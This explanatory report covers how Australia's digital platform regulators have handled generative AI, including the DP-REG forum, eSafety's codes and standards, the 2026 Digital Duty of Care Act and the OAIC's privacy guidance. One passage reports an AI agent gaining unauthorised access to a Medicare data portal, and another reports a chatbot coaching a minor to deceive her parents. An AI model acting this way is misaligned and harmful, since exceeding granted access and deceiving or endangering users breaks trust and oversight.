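# How Australia's digital platform regulators have acted on generative AI

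## The four regulators, their powers and their joint work on AI

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or code in response to a prompt. Australia regulates it largely through laws that predate current products. Several agencies share this work, and four of them oversee digital platforms. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) deals with competition and consumer law, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) with broadcasting and telecommunications, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety) with online safety, and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) with privacy. In March 2022 they formed the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), a voluntary arrangement for sharing information and working together on search engines, social media, messaging services, online marketplaces and similar businesses.

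DP-REG has no powers of its own to make rules, investigate companies or impose fines, so any binding action these agencies have taken on AI came from one of them acting under its own Act. Through the forum, they have studied the technology together, made joint submissions to the government and kept one another informed.

### Statutes and tools

The heads of the four agencies signed DP-REG's *Memorandum of Understanding* in May and June 2026. It lists the Act that established each member. The table adds the tools that matter most for generative AI.

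| Regulator | Statute | Remit | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCC | Competition and Consumer Act 2010 | Competition, consumer protection, fair trading | Inquiries; court action |
| ACMA | Australian Communications and Media Authority Act 2005 | Broadcasting, telecommunications, radiocommunications, spam, telemarketing, interactive gambling | Rule-making for broadcasters and telecommunications companies; reports on the platforms' voluntary disinformation code |
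| eSafety | Online Safety Act 2021 | Online safety | Enforceable codes and standards; compulsory reporting by providers; court action |
| OAIC | Australian Information Commissioner Act 2010 (the office); Privacy Act 1988 (the privacy rules) | Privacy, freedom of information | Guidance; investigations; court action |

These tools differ greatly in how strongly they affect a company. The ACCC enforces the Australian Consumer Law, the national law against misleading conduct, unfair contract terms and unsafe products. That law covers AI products as it does other products, but in a serious case the ACCC has to persuade a court. Its inquiries end in recommendations to the government.

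eSafety can move faster. Industry bodies draft an industry code of online safety rules, and the code becomes enforceable once eSafety registers it. Where a draft does not give adequate safeguards, eSafety can write the rules itself, as an industry standard. It can also send a provider a transparency notice, a legal demand for a report on the provider's safety measures. For a new AI product this is probably the shortest route any of the four has from a concern to a binding rule.

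The OAIC applies the 13 Australian Privacy Principles, the rules in the Privacy Act on collecting, using, disclosing and protecting personal information. Parliament wrote them without chatbots in mind, so the OAIC's guidance on how they apply matters a good deal. The ACMA has firm powers over broadcasters and telecommunications companies but much weaker ones over false information on digital platforms, where it reviews how companies perform under a voluntary code.

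### From the 2023 agenda to the paper on large language models

The heads of the four agencies met on 20 June 2023 and made generative AI a priority for the 2023–24 financial year. Their communiqué, the OAIC's *Digital Platform Regulators Forum puts generative AI on agenda* (2023), committed them to "understanding and assessing" the technology's benefits, risks and harms and working out where it overlapped with each agency's remit. Staff had already examined large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, during 2022–23 and had a paper close to publication. By then the forum also had three working groups, covering technology, codes and regulation, and data and research.

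On 1 June 2023 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened a consultation called "Safe and responsible AI in Australia", about how regulation might reduce the risks of AI. The four regulators sent a joint submission in July. When DP-REG (2023) publicised it that September, it said the regulators had examined the potential effects of AI on each member's existing framework and supported an approach that took those frameworks into account. According to DP-REG's review of the 2023–24 year, the submission was meant to explain how the members were working together and how their laws currently applied to AI. The four agencies had an obvious interest in emphasising the laws they already administered, but that doesn't make their argument wrong, since misleading a customer is unlawful whether a person or a chatbot wrote the words.

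DP-REG's *Examination of Technology – Large Language Models* followed on 25 October 2023 and explained the systems for a general reader. A large language model learns statistical relationships from vast amounts of text. It turns a prompt into numbers, passes them through layers of a neural network, and converts the result back into words, predicting what should come next. The regulators then listed what could go wrong in each of their fields, but stated that the paper "does not consider the specific application of Australian laws" and proposes no reforms. They attached the July submission to cover the legal side.

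The regulators' main consumer protection concern was scams. A scammer can feed a bank's genuine messages into a model to produce a better imitation, without the bad grammar that used to give scam emails away, and can use a chatbot to keep a conversation going with the victim. The regulators also saw a subtler risk in ordinary use. A search engine returns a list of sites to compare, while a chatbot may give a single, confidently worded answer that has no sources and may be wrong.

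In the competition chapter, the regulators wrote that few companies have the data, computing power and money needed to train these systems. A start-up may need to rent computing power from Microsoft, Google or Amazon while competing with them. The regulators were sceptical of the claim, common in 2023, that chatbots would break Google's hold on search, because large platforms tend to acquire or copy new technology quickly. They pointed to Neeva, a small search company that had built AI answers with citations but still announced its exit in May 2023. They also listed conduct to watch for: a chatbot that steers users towards its owner's products, a popular AI service that works only with the same company's browser, or a platform that withholds data from rivals.

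In discussing the media, the regulators described models that produce authoritative-sounding errors and websites that publish machine-written articles in bulk. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found 49 such sites in seven languages by May 2023. News publishers had a separate complaint, that chatbot companies could use their reporting in answers without paying for it.

Privacy problems could arise from collecting training data from public websites, often without the knowledge of the people described there, and from what users typed into the chatbot. The chatbot's output could also cause them. A mayor in regional Victoria was considering a defamation action against OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely named him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower.

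Some of the most disturbing examples concern online safety, including reports that My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, had coached a user who claimed to be 13 on how to deceive her parents about meeting a 31-year-old man. Here the regulators did recommend that industry, rather than Parliament, act by adopting Safety by Design, eSafety's principle that companies build protections into a product from the start. They referred readers to the position statement on generative AI that eSafety had issued two months earlier.

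The regulators acknowledged gaps in the paper. It omits copyright, bias and discrimination because these issues cut across the remits of all four regulators or fall outside them. The regulators also described their own difficulties. The people who understand the models best tend to work for the companies under regulation, and code and technical records may be held overseas, where Australian investigators cannot easily get them. Responsibility for a harmful output might belong to the developer of the model or to the business that built a product on it, and it was not yet clear how to divide it. The regulators also worried that machine-written submissions could swamp their public consultations.

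### Multimodal models and the guardrails proposal

In May 2024 the members wrote jointly to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, explaining each regulator's role and giving examples of its AI work. On 19 August they published a more substantial work, a working paper on multimodal foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that handle several kinds of material, such as text, images and sound. According to DP-REG's review of 2024–25, the paper covered regulatory frameworks as well as challenges and implications in each member's field. Ten months earlier, the regulators had left the legal question to an attachment.

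A single harm can fall under more than one regulator's remit. The 2023 paper's consumer chapter, for instance, covers impersonation as a tool for scams, its media chapter covers text that mimics news outlets or government organisations, and its online safety chapter covers fake personas used for grooming and sexual extortion. Each agency would see a different part of the problem, and none of the four statutes covers all of it. This is the best case for having a forum, since a victim is unlikely to know which regulator to approach and the first agency to hear of the problem may not be the one that can act.

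The August paper informed a submission on the government's September 2024 proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. APSCo's *AI Mandatory Guardrails in High-Risk Settings* (2024), a note for members of a staffing-industry association, summarises the plan: a definition of high-risk AI, ten guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy it, and three ways of making them law, one of which was a standalone Australian AI Act. The plan focused on testing, transparency and accountability, and its measures included labelling AI systems. The choice of how to legislate mattered a good deal to the regulators because a new Act would operate alongside their existing statutes and could cover some of the same conduct.

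DP-REG (2024) addressed its response to the secretary of the industry department and published it on 4 October. In it, the members commented on the options for making the guardrails mandatory and described their joint work on AI up to that point.

The effect of these submissions is hard to establish. In its annual review, DP-REG says its work "helped to inform" the government's approach to AI, but an agency's account of its own influence deserves some caution. One use of the working papers is easier to trace. In a June 2025 statement, DP-REG noted that the ACCC had drawn on the forum's papers on AI and algorithms when it examined how generative AI might affect competition in related markets. This result is modest, but the forum exists to produce joint research that members with legal powers can use in their own inquiries.

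### A permanent forum, and a memorandum

The June 2025 statement concerned the final report of the ACCC's Digital Platform Services Inquiry, a five-year study of digital markets. One of the report's six recommendations was that the government endorse DP-REG as a permanent forum. The members welcomed this and said permanent status would help them monitor issues that span their responsibilities, carry out joint research without duplicating one another's work, and keep regulation coherent. They compared the forum to the United Kingdom's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Permanent status would make DP-REG more secure, but none of the activities the members listed amounts to a new power, and decisions would stay with the bodies that already make them.

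By then the run of joint papers on AI had slowed. The fourth working paper in DP-REG's *Publications*, from September 2025, is about immersive technologies. The work program for 2026 names AI models among the forum's priorities, under the heading of understanding, assessing and responding to the benefits and harms of technology, but DP-REG's planned activities for the next twelve months included no project specifically on AI. It planned expert panels and skills-sharing sessions for staff, meetings with civil society groups, and possible joint statements on urgent issues. Many consumers and small businesses have no outside body to turn to in a dispute with a platform, and in the most developed item the members undertook to find where the gaps are. AI could come up in any of these activities but is not guaranteed to.

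The program also promised a memorandum of understanding, which took effect when the last of the four members signed it on 2 June 2026. AdNews' *Regulators join forces on digital platform oversight* (2026) described it as "a tighter way of working together", which is fair as a description of procedure. Each agency now names a contact officer. An agency can request information in writing, giving its reason and saying who else might see the material. The agency that holds the information can share it if it reasonably believes that doing so would help another member or the forum, no law prevents it, and the recipient has agreed to take it. It can attach conditions, which the recipient must follow unless the law requires otherwise or the provider consents in writing. The memorandum also allows for joint training and staff exchanges.

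DP-REG's memorandum creates no binding legal, financial or resource obligations. A member may decline all or part of a request "for any reason", unless another law requires it to share. Disagreements go from the contact officers to their managers and then, as a last resort, to the forum's own steering committee, with no outside arbiter. Any member can leave on 14 days' written notice, and the agreement continues among the rest.

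Suppose eSafety learned, through a transparency notice, that a chatbot provider was storing children's conversations in a way that would trouble the OAIC. The OAIC could ask for the information, and eSafety could share it if its own secrecy rules allowed. But if eSafety chose to withhold it, perhaps to protect an investigation, the OAIC could not use the memorandum to compel disclosure. This discretion is reasonable because each agency answers for confidential information under its own statute, and a voluntary agreement cannot override an Act of Parliament. DP-REG announced that each regulator would continue to carry out its statutory functions independently.

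The memorandum does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Its definition of a digital platform lists search engines, social media, messaging services and marketplaces, among others, and leaves the list open. A search engine with an AI assistant clearly fits. A standalone chatbot could be covered only because the list is open, and the members' earlier work suggests that they would include it.

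### The AI safety regulator proposed in November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator, separate from the forum, and new duties for companies developing the most advanced AI. The plans were a response to a security breach in June, when an OpenAI agent, an AI system that can carry out tasks by itself, gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal connected with the public health insurance scheme.

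The plan is narrower than the 2024 guardrails, which were to cover any organisation developing or deploying high-risk AI. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government defines frontier companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, the proposed requirements include risk assessments, security controls during development and deployment, third-party model evaluations, incident reports to officials, and continuing disclosure of each company's safety and security framework. Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise companies.

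A rapid review of the Medicare incident has gone further, with 18 recommendations that include a duty to report misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct by an AI system that departs from what its developers or users intended (EconoTimes, *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident*, 20 November 2026). The review also raises possible changes to the criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct.

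None of this is law yet, and the government had set no date for introducing a bill when it announced the proposal. Mills (2026) reports that a bill is expected in early 2027 and that the size of the penalties is still unspecified. The article's headline, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, treats the proposal as already enacted. The duties reported so far cover the security and testing of the most advanced models. The existing regulators would presumably remain responsible for misleading claims about AI products, careless use of personal information and harmful material from chatbots. A single incident could easily involve both the new agency and one of the four.

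## eSafety: from a position statement to enforceable rules

eSafety published its position statement on generative AI in August 2023, by which time Australians were already reporting harm. That month it received its first reports of students using AI to make sexually explicit content to bully other students. Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material had come in earlier, along with a small but growing number about deepfake pornography, which puts a real person's likeness into fake sexual images or video. eSafety gave no totals, so the reports show that the misuse had begun but not how common it was. In eSafety's *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI*, the release that accompanied the statement, Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, also warned about the effect on child abuse investigations. Specialists who identify victims may be unable to tell a picture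 of a child who needs rescuing from a synthetic one.

eSafety later summarised the statement as covering the generative AI lifecycle, giving examples of use and misuse, and explaining how the Online Safety Act applies. A company can prevent different harms at different stages of the lifecycle. While gathering training data, it can seek informed consent, which also bears on the privacy duties that the OAIC oversees. Before release, it can carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, and violet-teaming, which adds a search for defences. Once the product is public, it can offer real-time support and reporting, pass serious cases to police or hotlines, and bring in outside auditors. eSafety also asked for well-resourced trust and safety teams and for designs suited to users' ages, backed by age checks.

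All of this was advice, which companies could legally ignore. Inman Grant argued that companies should act early because a regulator that only responds after the event would face "a huge game of whack-a-troll". That is a good reason to do safety work before release and to make some of it compulsory, which eSafety was already trying to do.

### The search engine code

In April 2022 eSafety asked industry bodies to draft codes for eight sections of the online industry, covering class 1 material, the most seriously harmful category in Australian online safety law. Class 1 material is anything that has been, or would be, refused classification under the national classification scheme. Class 1A covers child sexual exploitation, pro-terror material, and extreme crime and violence. Class 1B covers other crime and violence and drug-related material. The industry bodies delivered their first drafts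 on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

They sent eSafety another draft of the search engine code in March 2023. By then, Google and Microsoft had announced that they would build generative AI into their search engines, but the draft did not address this. On 31 May, eSafety put off its decision for this reason, according to its *Summary of Reasons* (2023). eSafety wanted safeguards against AI-generated child sexual abuse material and extremist propaganda. Inman Grant later called the draft "clearly no longer fit for purpose" in eSafety's *Search engine code gets green light with new AI protections*.

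The industry bodies submitted a revised code on 6 July and, after more comments from eSafety, another on 14 August. According to eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*, the agency registered the August version on 12 September 2023. It took effect on 12 March 2024, about three months after the codes for five other sections of the industry did. The companies had a reason to cooperate, because the alternative was a standard written by eSafety.

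The definitions do much of the work. eSafety's *Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2023) treats an AI-written answer or summary as a search result, just like a list of links. Class 1 material also includes synthetic material, so a general duty to reduce access to it extends to whatever the search engine's own AI produces. The code has several more specific AI duties. A search provider must:

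- consider, when it first reviews its risks, what its AI features do, which datasets trained them, and whether people could use them to generate class 1 material;
- test its algorithms regularly and adjust them where appropriate, so that class 1A material is harder to find;
- use suitable protections, such as classifiers (programs that sort harmful content from harmless), adversarial testing, or standing instructions to the model;
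- take appropriate steps to keep child sexual abuse material out of AI-written answers and summaries;
- work to reduce the risks of synthetic material that people may reach through search, and research tools that help them recognise deepfake images;
- review the risks again before it adds a feature that would significantly increase them;
- make clear, where relevant, when a person is using an AI feature.

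Some of these requirements closely resemble the advice in the position statement. Adversarial testing is a form of red-teaming, for example, and the code's heading for reviews of new features is "safety by design assessments". But providers now have to do them, and eSafety can ask for an annual report on how they have complied.

But many of the duties are to take "appropriate steps", so the code generally requires effort rather than a particular result. If an abusive image appeared in an AI summary, that alone would probably not prove a breach. eSafety would have to look at what the provider had done to prevent it. Such a standard is probably unavoidable for systems whose output no one can fully predict, though it gives companies some room to argue about what was appropriate.

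The code also excludes standalone chatbots and image generators. It covers AI features only if they are part of a search engine's search function. Standalone services fall under whichever other code or standard best fits their purpose.

### The standard for AI services and model-hosting sites

Many standalone AI products are designated internet services (DIS), a legal category that covers most websites and apps other than social media, messaging and on-demand services. The industry bodies had drafted a code for this category too, but eSafety refused to register it on 31 May 2023 because it did not provide appropriate community safeguards. eSafety wrote an industry standard instead. It published a draft that November and received 51 written submissions on the draft and a companion standard for messaging and similar services, according to its *Explanatory Statement* (2024).

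Inman Grant signed the standard on 19 June 2024, and eSafety registered it two days later. Parliament could disallow it until 18 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Online Safety Industry Standard 2024 under the Online Safety Act 2021*. It came into force on 22 December, almost nineteen months after eSafety rejected the industry draft. The search engine code, which industry agreed to rewrite, took a little over nine months from the date of that rejection. Writing the standard itself gave eSafety control over the content but took longer than having industry rewrite a code.

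eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) sorts services by the risk they pose. Four groups matter for generative AI.

| Kind of service | What it does | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High impact generative AI service | Lets people create material and could produce sexually explicit or more serious content, without controls that make this risk immaterial | Ban class 1A material in its terms; detect and remove known child abuse and pro-terror material; deter misuse; employ enough skilled staff; handle complaints |
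| Model distribution platform | Offers AI models and lets users upload them | Set safety terms for uploaders; act on models that people use to create child exploitation or pro-terror material |
| Enterprise service | Supplies pre-trained models for other organisations to build into their products | Give eSafety information on request; report certain changes |
| Other services with AI features | Vary widely | In most cases, assess the risk before launch and take on duties according to the result |

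The definition of a high impact generative AI service excludes any service whose controls make the risk of generating the material it covers "immaterial". An image generator that reliably refuses sexual requests can therefore avoid many of the duties that apply to one that will undress anyone in a photograph. This gives companies a legal incentive to follow Safety by Design, because those that build in good protections have less to do afterwards. However, much depends on how "immaterial" is interpreted, and the provider will usually be the first to judge whether its own controls are good enough.

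A provider that stays in the group must remove child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material as soon as practicable after learning of it. It must close the accounts of people who repeatedly break its terms on such material and stop them from opening new ones. If it finds material that it believes is evidence of a serious and immediate threat to someone in Australia, it must tell the police or another authority. It must also enforce its terms of use and, if eSafety takes it to court for failing to do so, produce evidence of what it did.

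The duty to detect material covers only "known" child sexual abuse material, meaning images that a recognised organisation has verified and recorded in a database. Software can compare a file with that database, and eSafety notes that an AI service may need to check the images people submit as well as those it generates. A newly generated image will not be in any database, so the separate duty to disrupt and deter misuse, which covers both new and known material, is especially important for AI. A provider does not have to adopt a detection tool that is technically infeasible, creates a systemic weakness or makes encryption less effective, but it must then take appropriate alternative action.

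Model distribution platforms such as Hugging Face host models made by other people, which users can download and run on their own computers. The standard requires a platform's terms to make account holders responsible for taking appropriate steps to minimise the risk that an uploaded model will generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If the platform learns that someone is using a model to generate such material, it must take appropriate action, which can include restricting access to the model. Restricting access doesn't stop people who already have a copy from using it, and the platform is generally not responsible for images they make and store elsewhere.

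The standard also partly settles who is responsible for harmful output, a question DP-REG's 2023 paper left open. A developer that sells a pre-trained model to businesses has very light duties, and most of the burden falls on the service that offers the model to the public. That service can see what its users are doing, which is a good reason to hold it responsible. But it may not be able to change how the model was trained, and a small business could be held responsible for weaknesses that only the developer can fix.

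### Expectations, reporting and age-restricted material

These rules operate alongside the Basic Online Safety Expectations, which the minister sets. The government amended the expectations in May 2024 to deal with developments in generative AI (HSF Kramer, *Key online safety measures and status*, 2025). They are not binding in themselves, but eSafety can use a transparency notice to find out how a provider meets them, which can reveal a good deal about safety measures that outsiders cannot see. For AI companies, the expectations sit between the position statement and the DIS standard, since a company can decline to follow an expectation but must account for what it has done.

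The codes and standards that began in 2023 and 2024 deal mainly with material that is unlawful or close to it. In July 2024 eSafety asked industry to also draft codes for content that adults may legally see but that children can come across. It later moved the deadline from December 2024 to 28 February 2025. Industry submitted nine codes, and eSafety first registered three of them, which cover search engines, enterprise hosting services, and internet carriage services such as telecommunications companies.

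The remaining six codes followed. Mondaq's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* describes the full set as an effort to keep children from seeing pornography, including deepfakes, and other high-impact material, such as content about self-harm.

These codes matter for AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. Companions may discuss sex or suicide with users of unknown age, and the codes require age checks when users try to reach harmful content of this kind. Inman Grant has called such chatbots deliberately addictive, but the codes deal more with content than with attachment. A chatbot could avoid every explicit subject and still encourage a lonely child to spend each evening with it, and an age check for pornography would do little to prevent that. Parliament took up this problem in 2026.

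### The Digital Duty of Care Act

The Australian Government's draft of the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) was dated 8 September and open for comment until 22 September. Parliament passed the bill on 25 November. Under the existing codes, eSafety and industry specify measures for each kind of service. The new law instead gives online services a general duty to find and reduce foreseeable risks before people get hurt. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, reports that platforms will have to assess their risks in writing every year.

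The Act replaces the present mix of industry codes and safety rules and takes effect in a year, according to Stan's *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (2026). *Digital duty of care*, a note on the September draft by the law firm Mallesons, listed the industry standards and the Basic Online Safety Expectations among the measures to be removed. The AI duties in the search code and the DIS standard may therefore have only about a year left in their present form. A general duty should cope better with new products, since no one has to redraft a code each time a company adds a feature, but it is less specific, so companies may find it harder to know when they have done enough.

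The Act adds to eSafety's powers over "nudify" services, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that eSafety will be able to remove both the apps and the content they produce. This power is more direct than the DIS standard, which regulates how a provider runs its service. The power over the apps is probably more valuable than the power over content, because removing images one at a time leaves the tool available to the next user.

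The House of Representatives added the chatbot provision by amendment and passed the bill on 28 October. Kate Chaney, an independent member, proposed the amendment and the government supported it, after Prime Minister Albanese had expressed concern about people who regard a chatbot as their best friend. The provision covers material or conduct that simulates emotional intimacy and also encourages a child to depend on it "in place of human relationships", according to the wording that Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) quotes from a Guardian report. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that children can still use chatbots.

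The amendment appears to have passed the Senate. In a report on the law as passed, Stan writes that chatbots will be barred from building emotional intimacy with children. If the October wording is unchanged, the ban is somewhat narrower, because a warm manner would not break the rule unless the chatbot also encouraged the child to depend on it. That encouragement could be difficult to prove. If a chatbot remembers a child's troubles and asks about them the next day, the conversation could be read as kind or as keeping the child from talking to anyone else.

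The government first proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million, but its deal with the Greens, a minor party whose Senate votes it needed, raised this to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The deal also provides for an external complaints body that should be quicker than the courts. It lets individuals and groups sue platforms that breach the duty, so a family would no longer have to wait for eSafety to take up its case. Low-risk services, such as a café's website, fall outside the law.

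Opponents object mainly on grounds of free speech. The Coalition, the main opposition, argued in the Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form* that the September draft gave the communications minister too much power and did too little to protect journalism. After the House amended the bill, opposition leader Angus Taylor still called it "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The United States ambassador, David Brat, said that vaguely defined harms, combined with such heavy fines, would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. This is plausible, because a company risks a fine for leaving something up and usually risks much less for taking it down.

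eSafety had answered a similar objection in 2024, when it introduced the DIS standard. In the explanatory statement, it argued that the standard does not limit lawful expression because Australian law already forbids people to generate, access or distribute the material in question. Classification also takes account of literary, artistic and educational merit. To the extent that the rules do restrict speech, eSafety considered them necessary and proportionate, and it added that abuse material can itself silence people. Adult survivors have described their anxiety at knowing that images of their abuse are still online.

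For child sexual abuse material, this answer is convincing, and few of the Act's critics would dispute it. It is less complete for class 1B material, where a company may have to guess whether a description of drug use or violence has enough merit to justify it. The Act also covers other content, such as material that promotes hatred of women. Communications minister Anika Wells has said this part targets material that pushes violence and harassment at children, not opinions about feminism. Platform moderators will have to draw that line many times a day, and they cannot rely on eSafety's 2024 argument when the speech is otherwise lawful.

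## The OAIC's guidance on personal information and AI

While eSafety got new rules written for generative AI, the OAIC mainly relied on the Privacy Act and explained how to follow it. On 21 October 2024 it published two guides, one for organisations that use commercial AI products and one for developers that train generative models or fine-tune them (adjust a trained model with a smaller, more specialised dataset).

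Neither guide adds a duty to the Act. The OAIC described them in its launch release, *New AI guidance makes privacy compliance easier for business*, as explaining how existing law applies and what the agency expects. In the developer guide, it separates legal requirements from good practice, which it labels as recommendations or suggestions. A company doesn't break the law by ignoring a suggestion. Ignoring the OAIC's reading of a requirement is riskier, because Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner, can investigate and make a formal finding. Companies can challenge her findings before the Administrative Review Tribunal, as the retailers Bunnings and Kmart both did over facial recognition in their stores.

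Personal information is information or an opinion about someone who is identified or reasonably identifiable, whether or not it is true. The OAIC therefore counts deepfakes and hallucinations (false statements that AI models generate) about such a person as personal information. On this view, ChatGPT's false story about the Victorian mayor was personal information, and the Act's accuracy rules could apply to it.

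### Collecting training data

The Australian Privacy Principles (APPs) apply before a developer has gathered any data. APP 1 requires organisations to have practices and systems that will keep them compliant with the law, and the OAIC recommends a privacy impact assessment, a structured study of how a project could affect people's privacy. The developer of a general-purpose model can't know every way people will use it, so the OAIC wants the assessment to continue as the uses become clearer.

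APP 3 limits collection to what an organisation reasonably needs. What a developer needs depends on the model's purpose. The OAIC expects that purpose to be current, since a vague plan for a future product would justify collecting almost anything. The developer of a model that drafts reports on brain scans needs scans and the matching medical reports, but may not need the patient details attached to the files. The test is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, whose developer could argue that nearly any text is useful.

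Organisations must also collect information lawfully and fairly, and from the person concerned unless that is unreasonable or impracticable. Web scraping, in which software copies material from websites in bulk, makes these requirements hard to meet. The OAIC regards scraping as generally covert, and covert collection as generally unfair, but it does not call all scraping unlawful. Much depends on how sensitive the information is, what harm could follow, whether the person chose to make it public, and what the developer does to protect them. Scraping an author's published interview would probably be easier to justify than scraping a stranger's photograph of someone leaving a clinic.

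Companies are therefore not automatically allowed to use publicly available data. The person it describes may not have posted it, and even if they did, they may not have expected a company to train a model on it. The Act treats "generally available publications" differently from other records, but the OAIC warns that a website does not qualify just because anyone can open it.

The rules are stricter for sensitive information, which includes information about health, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. A developer needs consent to collect it unless an exception applies. The OAIC gives the example of scraped profile pictures that are clear enough to recognise people and infer their race or a medical condition. The people in the pictures have not consented just because a website failed to block scrapers. Without consent or an exception, the developer must delete the material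 from the dataset. Taken literally, these rules are very demanding for anyone who trains on a large part of the web, because ordinary writing often mentions illness, religion and politics.

Similar checks apply to third-party datasets. A developer that licenses a dataset can ask for contractual assurances about where the information came from. A developer that uses a free archive such as Common Crawl usually can't negotiate these assurances, and may itself have to remove personal information.

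The OAIC had already worked on scraping with privacy regulators abroad. In a joint statement in August 2023, aimed mainly at social media companies, the regulators reminded companies that privacy law still covers publicly accessible information and that they should protect it from unlawful scraping. According to the OAIC's internal briefing notes from November 2025, it and 16 international counterparts issued a concluding statement in October 2024 that called for regular reviews of those protections and for any permissible scraping to be done lawfully. Unlike the guide, which deals with developers who copy the data, the statements concentrate on the websites that hold it.

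APP 1 requires developers to have a clear, up-to-date privacy policy, and APP 5 requires them to take reasonable steps to tell people about the collection of their information. A statement in the policy does not usually satisfy APP 5. Since developers who scrape data have no contact details for most of the people affected, the OAIC accepts that a public notice may have to suffice. The notice should describe the categories of information and the kinds of websites it came from, with their addresses if possible. The OAIC also recommends leaving a reasonable time between the notice and the training. This gives people little protection, because they would have to find the notice and then work out whether their own words were on one of the sites.

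APP 10 requires reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate. What is reasonable depends on the model's intended use. The OAIC asks for less when a system writes songs than when it summarises insurance claims for an assessor. Possible steps include checking the training data, testing for biased or false output, labelling AI-made content, and providing a way to correct the system. If a developer presents the output as a probable guess, complete accuracy may not be required, but the developer must make the limits clear. A disclaimer seems to help the user who reads it more than a person the model has defamed.

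The guide leaves out APP 8 on sending information overseas, APP 11 on security and destruction, APP 12 on access and APP 13 on correction. All four still bind developers. Access and correction are among the hardest to apply to a model. For example, it is difficult for a company to remove a false statement from one.

### Reusing old customer records

Many companies want to use data they already hold for AI. The main rule for this is APP 6, which allows an organisation to use personal information for the primary purpose for which it was collected. Use for any other purpose is a secondary use, which requires consent or an exception. The exception most relevant to AI applies if the person would reasonably expect the secondary use and it is related to the primary purpose, or directly related if the information is sensitive.

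A furniture retailer, for example, might want to give a developer several years of transcripts from its online help desk to fine-tune a model that will answer future customers. The retailer collected the transcripts to deal with each customer's problem, so training is a secondary use.

The retailer will probably struggle to show that customers would reasonably have expected this use of their information. The test is what a properly informed, reasonable person would expect, particularly at the time of collection. A customer who complained about a late sofa in 2019 is unlikely to have expected the conversation to be used to train a language model, and the retailer's notices at the time did not mention it. Updating the privacy policy now will generally not be enough to establish that expectation.

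The retailer has a stronger case on related purpose, because a model that helps the same business answer customers is fairly closely linked to the original conversations. The link would be much weaker if the developer planned to sell the model to other shops. But the exception requires both parts, so a close link is not enough if customers had no reason to expect the use.

The OAIC's examples show how much the timing of notice matters. In one, a social media company updates its policy in 2024, then uses posts going back to 2010 to train a model it will sell. The OAIC would not permit this where the training is too loosely linked to the purpose for which the posts were collected and users would not have expected it. In another, a chatbot provider places a sentence above the box where users type, saying it will use their conversations to improve the chatbot. The OAIC thinks this is probably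 within users' expectations.

The retailer could ask customers for consent, which would have to be informed, voluntary, current and specific, and given by someone with the capacity to consent. General agreement to a privacy policy is not enough. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *De-identified data and AI* notes that making consent a condition of service would also raise consumer-law concerns.

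An opt-out would be easier, but the OAIC is inconsistent about how much it achieves. In some passages of the developer guide, it advises companies that cannot clearly meet the exception to seek consent "and/or" offer an opt-out, while in others it uses "and". The difference matters a great deal because few people answer such emails and the OAIC warns against treating silence as consent. The OAIC also gives a similar example, in which a bank informs current and former customers, offers an opt-out and apparently satisfies APP 6. The guidance probably means that a well-publicised opt-out can help bring the use within customers' expectations, but the retailer would be unwise to rely on it for a transcript in which someone explains a disability while arranging a delivery.

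De-identification, which means removing or altering details so that nobody is reasonably identifiable, may avoid most of this difficulty. In the bank example, the OAIC asks whether it is possible before turning to consent. The retailer can delete names, addresses and order numbers, but a customer who describes the fire that destroyed their house may still be recognisable. De-identifying records is itself a secondary use, so the retailer has to be able to justify it. Successfully de-identified records are no longer personal information. De-identification is probably the retailer's best option, since the model has to learn how staff solve problems and has little need for customers' names.

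### Advice for organisations that use AI

Most organisations will buy an AI product or use a free one. The OAIC's *Guidance on privacy and the use of commercially available AI products* advises them to check that a product suits the intended task, find out who can see the information staff enter, and arrange for human oversight. It also advises them to keep reviewing the product after they start using it, and to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot. The OAIC adds that an organisation should not use an AI product simply because it is available.

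Both the information put into an AI product and its output can count as personal information. If a company uses AI to infer that a customer is ill, it has collected health information about that customer and usually needs consent. The OAIC also describes a training company that asked a chatbot for fictional examples of workplace hazards for a course at an Australian prison. One of the examples was a real case involving a former employee of the prison, and it included people's full names and details from a court case that was still under way.

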